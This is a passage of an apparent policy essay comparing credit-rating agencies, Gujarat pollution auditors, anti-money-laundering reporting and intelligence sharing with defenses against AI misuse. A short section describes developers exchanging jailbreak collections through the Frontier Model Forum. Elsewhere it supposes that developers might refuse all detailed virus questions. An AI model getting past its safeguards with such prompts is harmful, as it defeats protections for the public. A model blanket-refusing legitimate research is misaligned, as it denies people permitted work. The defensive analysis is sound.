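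Peter Wallison, the fourth dissenter, blamed government housing policy. He calculated that it had led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages, and argued that there would have been no crisis without them. The majority answered that loans that went through the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had performed much better than those in Wall Street's securities. Among loans to borrowers with similarly low credit scores, 6.2% of those that went through Fannie and Freddie were seriously behind on payments at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of those in Wall Street's securities.

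Both dissents mainly explain why so many bad loans existed, whereas the ratings problem is that so few gatekeepers stopped them. But the three commissioners' explanation adds a common cause that no reform of ownership or payment would remove. When borrowing is cheap everywhere, every gatekeeper faces clients and investors who want to hear that an investment is safe.

### Incentives or honest mistakes?

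S&P began charging issuers instead of investors in 1974, four years after Moody's. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, as measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

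Higher ratings could also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than those paid by investors. Perhaps issuers shared more information with an agency they had hired. These studies concern ordinary company bonds in the 1970s, which were much easier to judge than CDOs, so a payment system that worked tolerably for those bonds may still have failed for CDOs.

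The evidence from CDOs reflects worse on the rating agencies. Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs and compared the AAA tranche that a top agency's main model supported with the one the agency approved. In the paper's 2009 draft, the approved tranches were on average 12.1% larger, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. The upward adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest model-supported AAA tranches. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA rating for 42.6% of the CDO, but the agency gave it to 69.4%. Neither the manager's experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained the pattern, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

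These adjustments made the ratings less accurate. An analyst may have good reasons to overrule a model, but honest judgment should have made the ratings more accurate. The draft also reports that only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs issued before April 2007 met the agency's own standard for AAA default risk.

People also made many honest mistakes. Luo, Tang and Wang calculated in *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2016) that better assumptions about defaults occurring together, with adequate data, would have reduced the amount of AAA securities that models supported by an average of 13%. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept many of the supposedly safest tranches and lost heavily on them, which suggests they didn't know the ratings were wrong. But their employees' bonuses depended on volume, so a banker could profit from a deal that ruined the bank.

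The two explanations work together. Deals went to agencies that erred by being too lenient rather than too strict, so ratings shopping would have favored optimistic mistakes even if every analyst had been honest.

Changing who pays might only change the bias. An investor who already owns a bond wants its rating to stay high, and *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that this can bias investor-paid ratings, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced the effect. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but argues that removing this incentive would not by itself make them accurate. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to deals, but the final law substituted a study, and the plan never took effect.

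### Random auditors in Gujarat

A similar plan did get a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, with factories instead of banks. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, although the rules included strong protections. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper one would cost, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

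Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
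- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter only 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant obeying the law. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%.

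Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing the rules about who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work, rather than from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly above the limit had little reason to improve. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

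The experiment can't show how much each part of the package contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers introduced it at all the plants in the new system at once. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and do no more work, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the engineers who checked them.

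The equivalent for AI would be a public body that collects fees from all developers, assigns each one an evaluator and has a second team repeat some of the tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and a standard way to measure pollution. AI has few qualified evaluators, and two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have to learn a client's business, which would suit AI too because evaluators need time to learn how a company's systems work. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because they feared the regulator, so honest evaluations would probably change little if nobody could act on them.

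### Would paid AI verifiers repeat the failure?

Scholl (2026) uses the rating agencies as his main warning against licensed, privately paid AI verifiers, the arrangement that Freedman, Hadfield and Clark favor. The agencies had government recognition too, he points out, but they would have lost customers immediately if they had refused to rate bad deals, whereas any penalty for approving those deals was years away and too small to threaten the agencies' survival. He doubts that governments would punish verifiers more harshly. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid fines of just $745,000, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

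Scholl thinks AI could be worse than finance in one respect. The banks stood to lose money if the loans failed, but some customers of an AI company might prefer a lenient verifier because they want more features and won't bear most of the harm if someone misuses the model.

The proponents rely on the threat of losing a license to keep verifiers strict. Freedman adds that expert organizations could keep the facts about a model separate from political decisions about what to do with them. The analogy with the rating agencies is imperfect, because until a 2006 law the Securities and Exchange Commission had almost no direct authority over the agencies whose ratings its rules relied on. Verifiers would be in a different position if a government actually reviewed their licenses.

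The evidence from Gujarat supports part of each argument. Auditors there also had licenses to lose, but still filed false reports because hardly anyone checked their readings. But the accuracy bonus weakens Scholl's objection that random assignment would remove the incentive to produce better tests, because auditors could earn more by being accurate rather than by pleasing the plant. The repeat readings also let the experimenters judge the auditors within weeks, without waiting for people to fall ill.

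## How well does the defense against money laundering work?

Banks also have to look for criminals among their own customers. Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime to make them seem to come from a lawful source. Banks screen many payments, most of them innocent, to find a few harmful ones. AI developers screen requests and DNA companies screen orders in much the same way, but banks have been doing it for much longer. Like Carr, but unlike most people who sold bad mortgages, launderers deliberately try to get past the gatekeepers.

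### From a cash deposit to a prosecution

When a drug dealer opens an account at an American bank, the bank has to find out who he is and what he will use the account for. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes the bank's other duties. If the dealer deposits more than $10,000 in cash, the bank must file a currency transaction report within 15 days. Launderers often split their deposits to stay below this limit, so the bank must also file a suspicious activity report on any activity worth $5,000 or more that it has reason to suspect, usually within 30 days of noticing it. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that the rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers can't avoid a report by following a simple formula.

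The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that serves as the country's financial intelligence unit. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in that year. FinCEN analyzes some of the reports itself, and 464 agencies can search its database. Police and prosecutors decide whether to open a case. Supervisors such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examine the banks and can fine those with weak controls.

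The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which RUSI's *Deep Impact?* calls the international standard setter, requires governments to apply its standards at home. It also grades countries and publishes a "grey list" of those with weak controls.

The dealer can choose his bank, so one lax bank may be enough to get his cash into the financial system. But if he then moves the money through other banks, each of them has a chance to notice it.

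### How much criminal money does it catch?

All the published estimates of the share of illicit money that authorities intercept are low. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's economic output, and found that authorities seized and froze less than 1% of illicit money (UN Information Service, *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009*, 2011). OCCRP's *Criminals may have laundered almost 3% of global GDP* gives a more exact figure of about 0.2%.

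Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that between 2010 and 2014 authorities in the EU froze 2.2% of the proceeds of crime and finally confiscated 1.1%, according to Statewatch's *EU* (2016). Europol also found that investigators followed up only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. But Britain and the Netherlands received over 65% of the EU's reports in 2014, according to TaxLive's *Europol report on anti-money laundering framework*, so the average is weak evidence about other countries.

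Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), estimates that anti-laundering rules help authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, or 0.1%. It puts the cost of compliance for banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion. Pol cautions in the abstract, reprinted in The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*, that the data were "poorly validated" and the findings could not be definitive.

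The main weakness of these percentages is the denominator, because criminal revenue can only be estimated. The UN estimate was consistent with the range of 2% to 5% of world output that the head of the International Monetary Fund gave in 1998, but the top of that range is two and a half times the bottom. Global Initiative (2011) advised treating the UN figures with caution. A later Europol report shows how much the percentage depends on the estimate used. According to Paulic, in *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, the same seizures, worth roughly €4 billion, amounted to 4.4% of criminal revenue on the lowest estimate and 2.2% on the highest. Europol thought even the highest estimate was too low.

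Seizure figures also leave out deterrence. If the rules had cut crime by a tenth, they would not show it. The price of laundering offers a rough clue. Takáts cites estimates that launderers charge their clients 5% to 15% of the money they handle, which costs criminals far more than seizures do. Criminals would pay some of that fee even if banks had no duties, since they would still have to hide their money from the police.

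Pol's comparison is somewhat unfair, because the system exists to prevent crime, not to earn back its costs. But nobody has shown that it prevents enough crime to justify $300 billion a year. FATF's "effectiveness" ratings don't show this either. Pol's earlier article, *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, found that they often count activity as results.

### What the reports contribute to investigations

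Defenders of the system prefer to judge it by how often investigators use bank filings in their cases. The head of criminal investigation at the American tax agency, the IRS (2026), calls the filings "often the first signal that something isn't right". His agents searched them in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025.

FinCEN's figures for the same agency are more informative. In 88.6% of the cases it opened that year, the main suspect appeared in at least one filing, but only 11.7% of its investigations began with a filing. So the reports help agents build cases much more often than they reveal new suspects. The 88.6% may overstate the reports' value, because it counts currency transaction reports, which honest businesses that handle a lot of cash also generate.

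FBI cases led to the conviction of 2,795 people linked to suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025. In the five FBI programs for which FinCEN gives figures, about 20,000 reports named people under investigation, or 0.4% of all those filed that year. Other agencies also use the reports, so the share useful to someone must be higher. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 91% found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

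Defenders can also argue that different kinds of institution notice different things. GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion* describes an analysis of 67,540 reports of possible human smuggling. Banks and similar institutions filed about 3% of the reports, but those reports covered about 61% of the money. Other businesses filed the rest. If only banks had been required to report, investigators would have missed most of the smaller payments.

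The system works much better when a victim reports the theft. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program. Authorities abroad froze half of it and returned $95.5 million. The victim knows that a crime has happened and where the money went, so nobody has to find the payment among millions of legitimate ones.

### Why banks report too much

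A bank may have to pay a large fine if it fails to report laundering, but a report on an innocent customer costs it very little. Takáts modeled the effect of these incentives. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction and forms an uncertain opinion of it. The bank can only report the transaction or stay silent, because a short report can't convey everything it knows. If it stays silent and the government later proves laundering, the bank pays a fine.

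Let β be the probability that the transaction is laundering, given what the bank has seen. Let I be the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transaction, F the fine and c the cost of filing a report. The bank saves money by reporting whenever

β × I × F > c

No transaction is certainly innocent, so a high enough fine makes it worth reporting everything. Suppose that one transaction in 1,000 is laundering and that the bank's monitoring classifies 90% of both kinds correctly. Filing a report costs $50, and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering. If we ignore the cost of monitoring, the bank behaves as follows:

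| Fine for each missed case | What the bank reports | Laundering among the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Below $112,000 | Nothing | – |
| $112,000 to about $9 million | The 10% of transactions that look suspicious | 1 in 112 |
| Above about $9 million | Everything | 1 in 1,000 |

With the highest fines, the government learns nothing from a report, because every transaction has one. Takáts calls this "crying wolf".

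The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government investigates those crimes harder, which raises I, so a smaller fine is enough to keep the bank careful, and over-reporting starts at a lower fine. Takáts therefore suspected that the tougher American fines after the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a mistake.

The American record fits the model. Fines and restitution rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of suspicious activity reports filed by banks grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999, and in 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not they suspected anything. This doesn't prove that over-reporting caused the decline in prosecutions, because prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001.

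Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that were inspected and banks that were not. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Both findings can be right, because in Takáts's model pressure on banks improves reporting until the pressure becomes excessive, and Italian banks may not have reached that point.

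Takáts proposed lower fines, a period of immunity for banks that report well, and a fee that banks would pay for each report. The fee would discourage unnecessary reports, which make the useful ones harder to find, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. Letting banks grade their suspicions might also help, although a bank that fears fines would have a reason to grade everything as serious.

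### Why banks drop whole groups of customers

A bank can also protect itself by closing the accounts of a whole category of customers, which bankers call de-risking. Suppose a bank serves 1,000 money-transfer businesses and earns $200 a year from each. It believes one of them is a front for criminals but can't tell which, and it sees a 5% chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $500 per customer, so the bank is better off dropping all 1,000, even though 999 are honest.

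In 2013 the British bank Barclays told about 250 money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order to keep its account open.

The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) found that small money-transfer companies, charities working in dangerous countries and foreign banks with little American business were most likely to lose access to banking services. It concluded that profit was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop these customers. Anti-money-laundering rules affect profit because checking a risky customer costs money, and a small customer may not bring in enough to cover it.

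Dropping these customers can also make laundering harder to detect. Some of them turn to informal transfer networks, which, as Takáts notes, usually leave no proper paper trail.

### A decade of warnings at TD Bank

Some banks report far too little suspicious activity. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, among other crimes. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One network gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Five employees conspired with another network and issued dozens of bank cards that the network used to withdraw money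 in Colombia.

Da Ying Sze, who later pleaded guilty, laundered money openly, often carrying bags of cash into the bank's branches. FinCEN found that the bank had filed more than 500 currency transaction reports, covering over $400 million, without naming him.

Senior executives had ordered that the bank's budget not grow from year to year, a policy the bank called the "flat cost paradigm". The policy weakened several layers of defense at once, as a budget cut at an AI developer could. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022, its investigators fell behind on alerts, and more than $5 billion moved through accounts that the bank had already decided to close.

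Outside institutions knew about TD Bank's weak controls, even though they missed much of the laundered money. FinCEN and the OCC both took action against the bank in 2013 for failing to report a fraud. Over the next decade, federal regulators and the bank's internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring. But none of them made the bank fix it until criminal and civil investigations were under way. The bank then nearly doubled its anti-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024.

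TD Bank owed FinCEN a record $1.3 billion in addition to the criminal penalty of over $1.8 billion. The OCC (2024) fined it another $450 million and restricted its growth. The bank spent $507 million in fiscal 2025 on fixing its US anti-money-laundering program and expected the work to continue through 2027, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*.

The lower fines that Takáts suggested would hardly have made TD Bank more careful. The bank saved money for years before it had to pay a penalty, so an earlier penalty might have done more than a larger one. The limit on the bank's growth seems especially well chosen, because prosecutors said the bank had put growth ahead of its legal duties.

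The case also gives defenders of the reports some support. FinCEN later honored it as one of seven prosecutions that made good use of them, according to Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement awards*.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

American regulators want banks to concentrate on the most serious risks. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes a rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026. Under the rule, regulators would judge banks on whether their controls are effective, while accepting that no bank can detect every illicit payment. This could reduce the fear that leads banks to report too much.

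The same proposal would require bank supervisors to consult FinCEN before taking significant action, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). That may make enforcement more consistent, but it would also add a step, and bank supervisors had already been too slow to act at TD Bank. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) points out that the rule would not change the reports or require the police to say which ones they use. The rule was still a proposal in September, according to American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026).

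Other changes make the authorities more dependent on banks. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, reports that the government has stopped requiring most companies to tell it who really owns them, while preparing new rules on what banks must find out about their customers. FinCEN proposed those rules in November, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence at Financial Institutions* (2026). Without those ownership reports, investigators have fewer other places to look if a bank fails to identify the owner of a shell company. FinCEN has also given investment advisers until January 2028 to start filing suspicious activity reports, two years later than planned, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes Two‑Year Delay Of The Investment Adviser AML Rule*.

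FedScoop reports that the Treasury's inspector general found FinCEN had not followed several requirements for protecting its data. Keeping the reports FinCEN receives in a central database makes them easier to search, but a breach could expose millions of them at once.

The European Union is centralizing some supervision, but there are no results to judge yet. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority began work in 2025, and most of a common set of rules will apply from July 2027. From 2028 the authority will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms that operate across borders, while national supervisors keep most of the others.

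### What carries over to AI misuse

Takáts's argument applies to any gatekeeper that is punished for missed cases but not for false reports. The new American rules on reporting flagged DNA orders could lead to the same over-reporting if suppliers come to fear punishment for a miss. The problem would be worse for chatbots, because attackers are so rare among their users. If one user in a million is planning an attack, and a developer reports 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, the police will receive about 1,100 reports for each real attacker reported.

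Refusing a customer is different, because the gatekeeper loses the sale. Like Takáts's fee, that loss discourages careless refusals, but it does little to protect customers who bring in little money. A DNA company might turn away a small laboratory that orders unusual viral sequences for the same reason a bank drops a small money-transfer company. An AI developer might refuse all detailed questions about viruses, and some honest researchers would then switch to downloaded models that nobody monitors.

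The tiny share of criminal money that authorities seize is a poor guide to the number of attackers that defenses against AI misuse would stop. A drug dealer has to launder money repeatedly, while Carr may need to succeed only once. Even if each deposit has only a 1% chance of exposing the dealer, 100 deposits give a 63% chance that at least one does.

Late reports are also much less useful against Carr. A bank can file a report weeks after a payment and still help convict the dealer years later. A DNA company has to stop a dangerous order before it ships, because a report filed afterward may only help investigators identify who caused an outbreak.

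Defenses against AI misuse should be easier to measure than defenses against money laundering, where the total amount laundered is unknown. Testers who send disguised orders or requests know how many they sent, so they can calculate the share that was caught, at least for the kinds of attack they thought to try.

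## Should independent defenders share what they know?

If Carr asks a chatbot about a virus and then orders part of its DNA, the developer and the DNA company each have one weak clue. Suppose that one person in a million is planning an attack, and that an attacker is 100 times as likely as anyone else to ask Carr's questions and 100 times as likely to place his order. Given either clue alone, the chance that Carr is planning an attack is about 1 in 10,000, and few companies would act on that. Someone who knew about both would put the chance at about 1 in 100, which justifies at least a phone call. The true figure would be lower, because honest virologists also do both things.

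But if the developer clears Carr and tells the DNA company so, the company may check him less carefully. Institutions need to share some evidence to catch attacks that are visible only when someone combines it, but if they share everything, they may come to make the same mistakes.

### What different agencies knew before September 11

The 9/11 Commission found that clues to the 2001 attacks had been scattered among American agencies. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI. Neither man was on a watchlist until late August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. A month later, FBI agents in Minneapolis who had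 not seen the memo helped detain Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who had been learning to fly a Boeing 747 in a simulator.

The commission wanted agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". It admitted that nobody could know whether any single step would have stopped the plot. The Phoenix and Minneapolis agents worked for the same organization, so a merger doesn't guarantee that people will combine their evidence.

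AI developers have a similar problem. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes a Russian influence operation it called Stop News, whose operators used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that they apparently made with other companies' models. OpenAI could see the prompts, and another developer could presumably see the videos, but neither could see the whole operation.

Research suggests that separate observers of the same hackers often see very different things. Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared two leading companies that sell data on cyberattacks. For 22 hacker groups that both tracked, only 2.5% to 4% of the technical clues overlapped on average. A defender who relied on one company would have missed most of the clues the other had.

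### What the agencies agreed on about Iraq

The Senate Intelligence Committee described the opposite failure in July 2004, shortly before the 9/11 Commission reported. American agencies had jointly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The committee blamed the failure partly on groupthink and on "layering", in which analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying over the doubts.

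The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose story turned out to be false. The agencies had shared the conclusion too widely while sharing too little of the evidence about its source, so analysts at other agencies did not know all the reasons to distrust him.

### The jury theorem

The mathematical argument for separate judgments dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now the jury theorem. Suppose that an odd number of judges, n, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

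Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. If p is above one-half, this probability approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. If p is below one-half, it approaches 0, so more judges make things worse.

Now suppose that half the time, all the judges simply follow one shared opinion, which is also right 70% of the time:

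| Judges, each right 70% of the time | Independent | Half the time, all follow one opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| 101 | more than 99.9% | 85.0% |

With the shared opinion, no number of judges can do better than 85%, which is only slightly better than five independent ones.

Gatekeepers rarely vote on a customer, but the theorem applies when several evaluators judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. It applies only imperfectly when they reason separately from the same test results. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2004 that adding jurors who all see the same evidence can't raise the group's accuracy above the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the test was badly designed, many careful evaluators may all draw the wrong conclusion from its results.

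Sharing can still be worthwhile, because it may make each evaluator more accurate. Suppose three evaluators decide by majority vote, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If sharing makes them agree every time, it has to raise each one's accuracy above 78.4% to improve their decisions. With 11 evaluators, it would have to raise it above 92.2%. Sharing is therefore easier to justify when there are only a few competent evaluators, as in AI, than when there are many.

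### How companies can follow each other into a mistake

Judges who decide in turn and see earlier decisions can also go wrong through an information cascade, in which people reasonably ignore their own evidence because of what others have done. Abhijit Banerjee described such cascades in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in separate work that year.

Suppose that five DNA companies consider Carr in turn. Each one's own check is right 70% of the time, and before checking, each thinks he is as likely to be dangerous as honest. Each can see the earlier companies' decisions but not their reasons:

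| Company | Its own check suggests | Earlier decisions | Its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | None | Approve |
| 2 | Honest | 1 approval | Approve |
| 3 | Dangerous | 2 approvals | Approve |
| 4 | Dangerous | 3 approvals | Approve |
| 5 | Dangerous | 4 approvals | Approve |

The third company reasons that two favorable checks outweigh its own unfavorable one. The fourth knows that the third would have approved Carr whatever it found, so it learns nothing from that approval and reasons the same way. All five companies approved him even though three of their five checks were unfavorable, and the next company will see what looks like overwhelming support.

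If a company whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own check, a cascade begins once one answer is two checks ahead. The chance that a long line of companies settles on the wrong answer is then

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.155

or about 15.5%, and adding companies doesn't reduce it. Eleven companies that checked him separately and took a majority vote would be wrong about 8% of the time.

Cascades also occur in laboratory experiments. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reported in 1997 that students guessing which of two urns an experimenter had used often followed earlier guesses against their own evidence. But in a 2010 analysis of 13 such experiments, Georg Weizsäcker found that people tended to stick with their own evidence when they would have done better to follow others. Real gatekeepers may therefore be less prone to cascades than the model predicts, although a company that loses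 a sale by refusing has an extra reason to accept someone else's approval.

A cascade is also fragile. It depends on checks by only a few companies, so one of them could end it by publishing what it found.

### Does seeing other people's answers make a group less accurate?

Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested the effect of shared estimates in a 2011 experiment with 144 students in Zurich. Groups of 12 students answered six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border and the number of murders in a year. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every individual answer, and some saw no answers.

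When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The narrower range of answers could also mislead an outsider, because the truth more often lay near its edge or outside it.

Other researchers have challenged the conclusion that influence harms a group. The psychologist Simon Farrell replied in the same year that the typical student had become more accurate, even if the group average had not. In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that group averages improved when everyone had the same number of contacts. Groups with one central member moved toward that person's estimate, whether it was good or bad. The equivalent danger in AI would be a forum whose other members defer to its largest developer.

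A study of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) suggests a compromise, which is to share within small groups but keep the groups independent of each other. People first answered factual questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on answers. Averaging the answers of just four groups was more accurate than averaging the first answers of the whole crowd.

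All these experiments used factual questions and involved no adversary. An attacker who knows that companies share their judgments could try to persuade the first company to approve, expecting the others to follow.

### What passes between AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit supported by large AI developers. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all the member firms signed an agreement to share information, though the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary.

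The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Threat information includes details about attackers who try to manipulate a model or break into a developer's systems. Capabilities of concern are dangerous things that models can do, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. According to the Forum's own *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which have helped them protect their models.

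Sharing a jailbreak can help five other developers fix the same weakness before attackers find it. But xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members, so Carr could take the same prompt to a company that never received the warning. A thief who stole the collection of shared jailbreaks could also use it to attack any model whose developer had not yet fixed the weaknesses.

Other industries use information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which the US government began to encourage in 1998. Banks, for example, use theirs to exchange the internet addresses that attackers use, samples of malicious software and warnings about new methods. Many centers mark each item with a color that shows how widely members may share it.

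### A wrong entry in a shared database

Online platforms share a more standardized kind of evidence through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). When a member finds a terrorist video, it can compute a hash, a fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the video, and add it to a shared database with a label. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others also match similar images or videos. The database contains no information about users.

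GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) reports 39 member platforms and a database of about 2.4 million hashes, which represent about 408,000 distinct items. Not all members use the database. Anthropic and TikTok joined GIFCT in 2025, and X, one of its founders, left.

Suppose a platform wrongly labels a news report as terrorist propaganda. Every participating member can then find copies of the report, with the wrong label attached. The entry doesn't automatically remove those copies from other platforms, because each member chooses which hashes to use and how to handle a match. But a cascade can begin if a busy reviewer sees that another company has already labeled the report and defers to that label.

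GIFCT (2022) reports that a member mistakenly added two hashes of a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit, then removed them after another member questioned them. For about 6% of the hashes that had received feedback, at least one reviewer thought the hash did not meet the database's criteria. GIFCT warns against applying that figure to the whole database, since members don't choose hashes for feedback at random. Some disagreements also reflected differences between company policies.

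Only about 2% of hashes had feedback at the end of 2025. For the rest, nobody can tell whether other members checked them and agreed or never looked. Some entries are also impossible to recheck because the company that added them has since deleted the original. Civil society organizations objected to the database's growing scope and lack of transparency in a letter published by CDT (2020), a digital rights group.

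Automatic enforcement makes such mistakes much worse. Meta once added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to its bank of prohibited images, and its systems removed copies from Facebook. Meta called this an "enforcement error" after the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, took up one user's appeal. In its final decision in 2022, the board found that 215 people had appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them had won, yet Meta had left the image that caused the removals in the bank.

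### Legal limits on sharing

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, but developers are unlikely to break it by exchanging jailbreaks. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats should not raise concerns. An agreement to refuse any customer that one developer has refused would be riskier, because it resembles a boycott.

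Privacy law restricts what companies can say about a particular person. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids communication services to disclose the contents of messages, but lets them warn the government of an emergency that threatens someone's life. If the act applies to chatbots, a developer might be allowed to warn the police about Carr but not to warn the DNA company. European data-protection law also requires companies to have a legal basis for passing on his details.

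The main American protection for sharing cyber-threat data is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that it shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims, exempts what they share from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it. The act has recently been unreliable:

- It expired on September 30, 2025.
- Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*.
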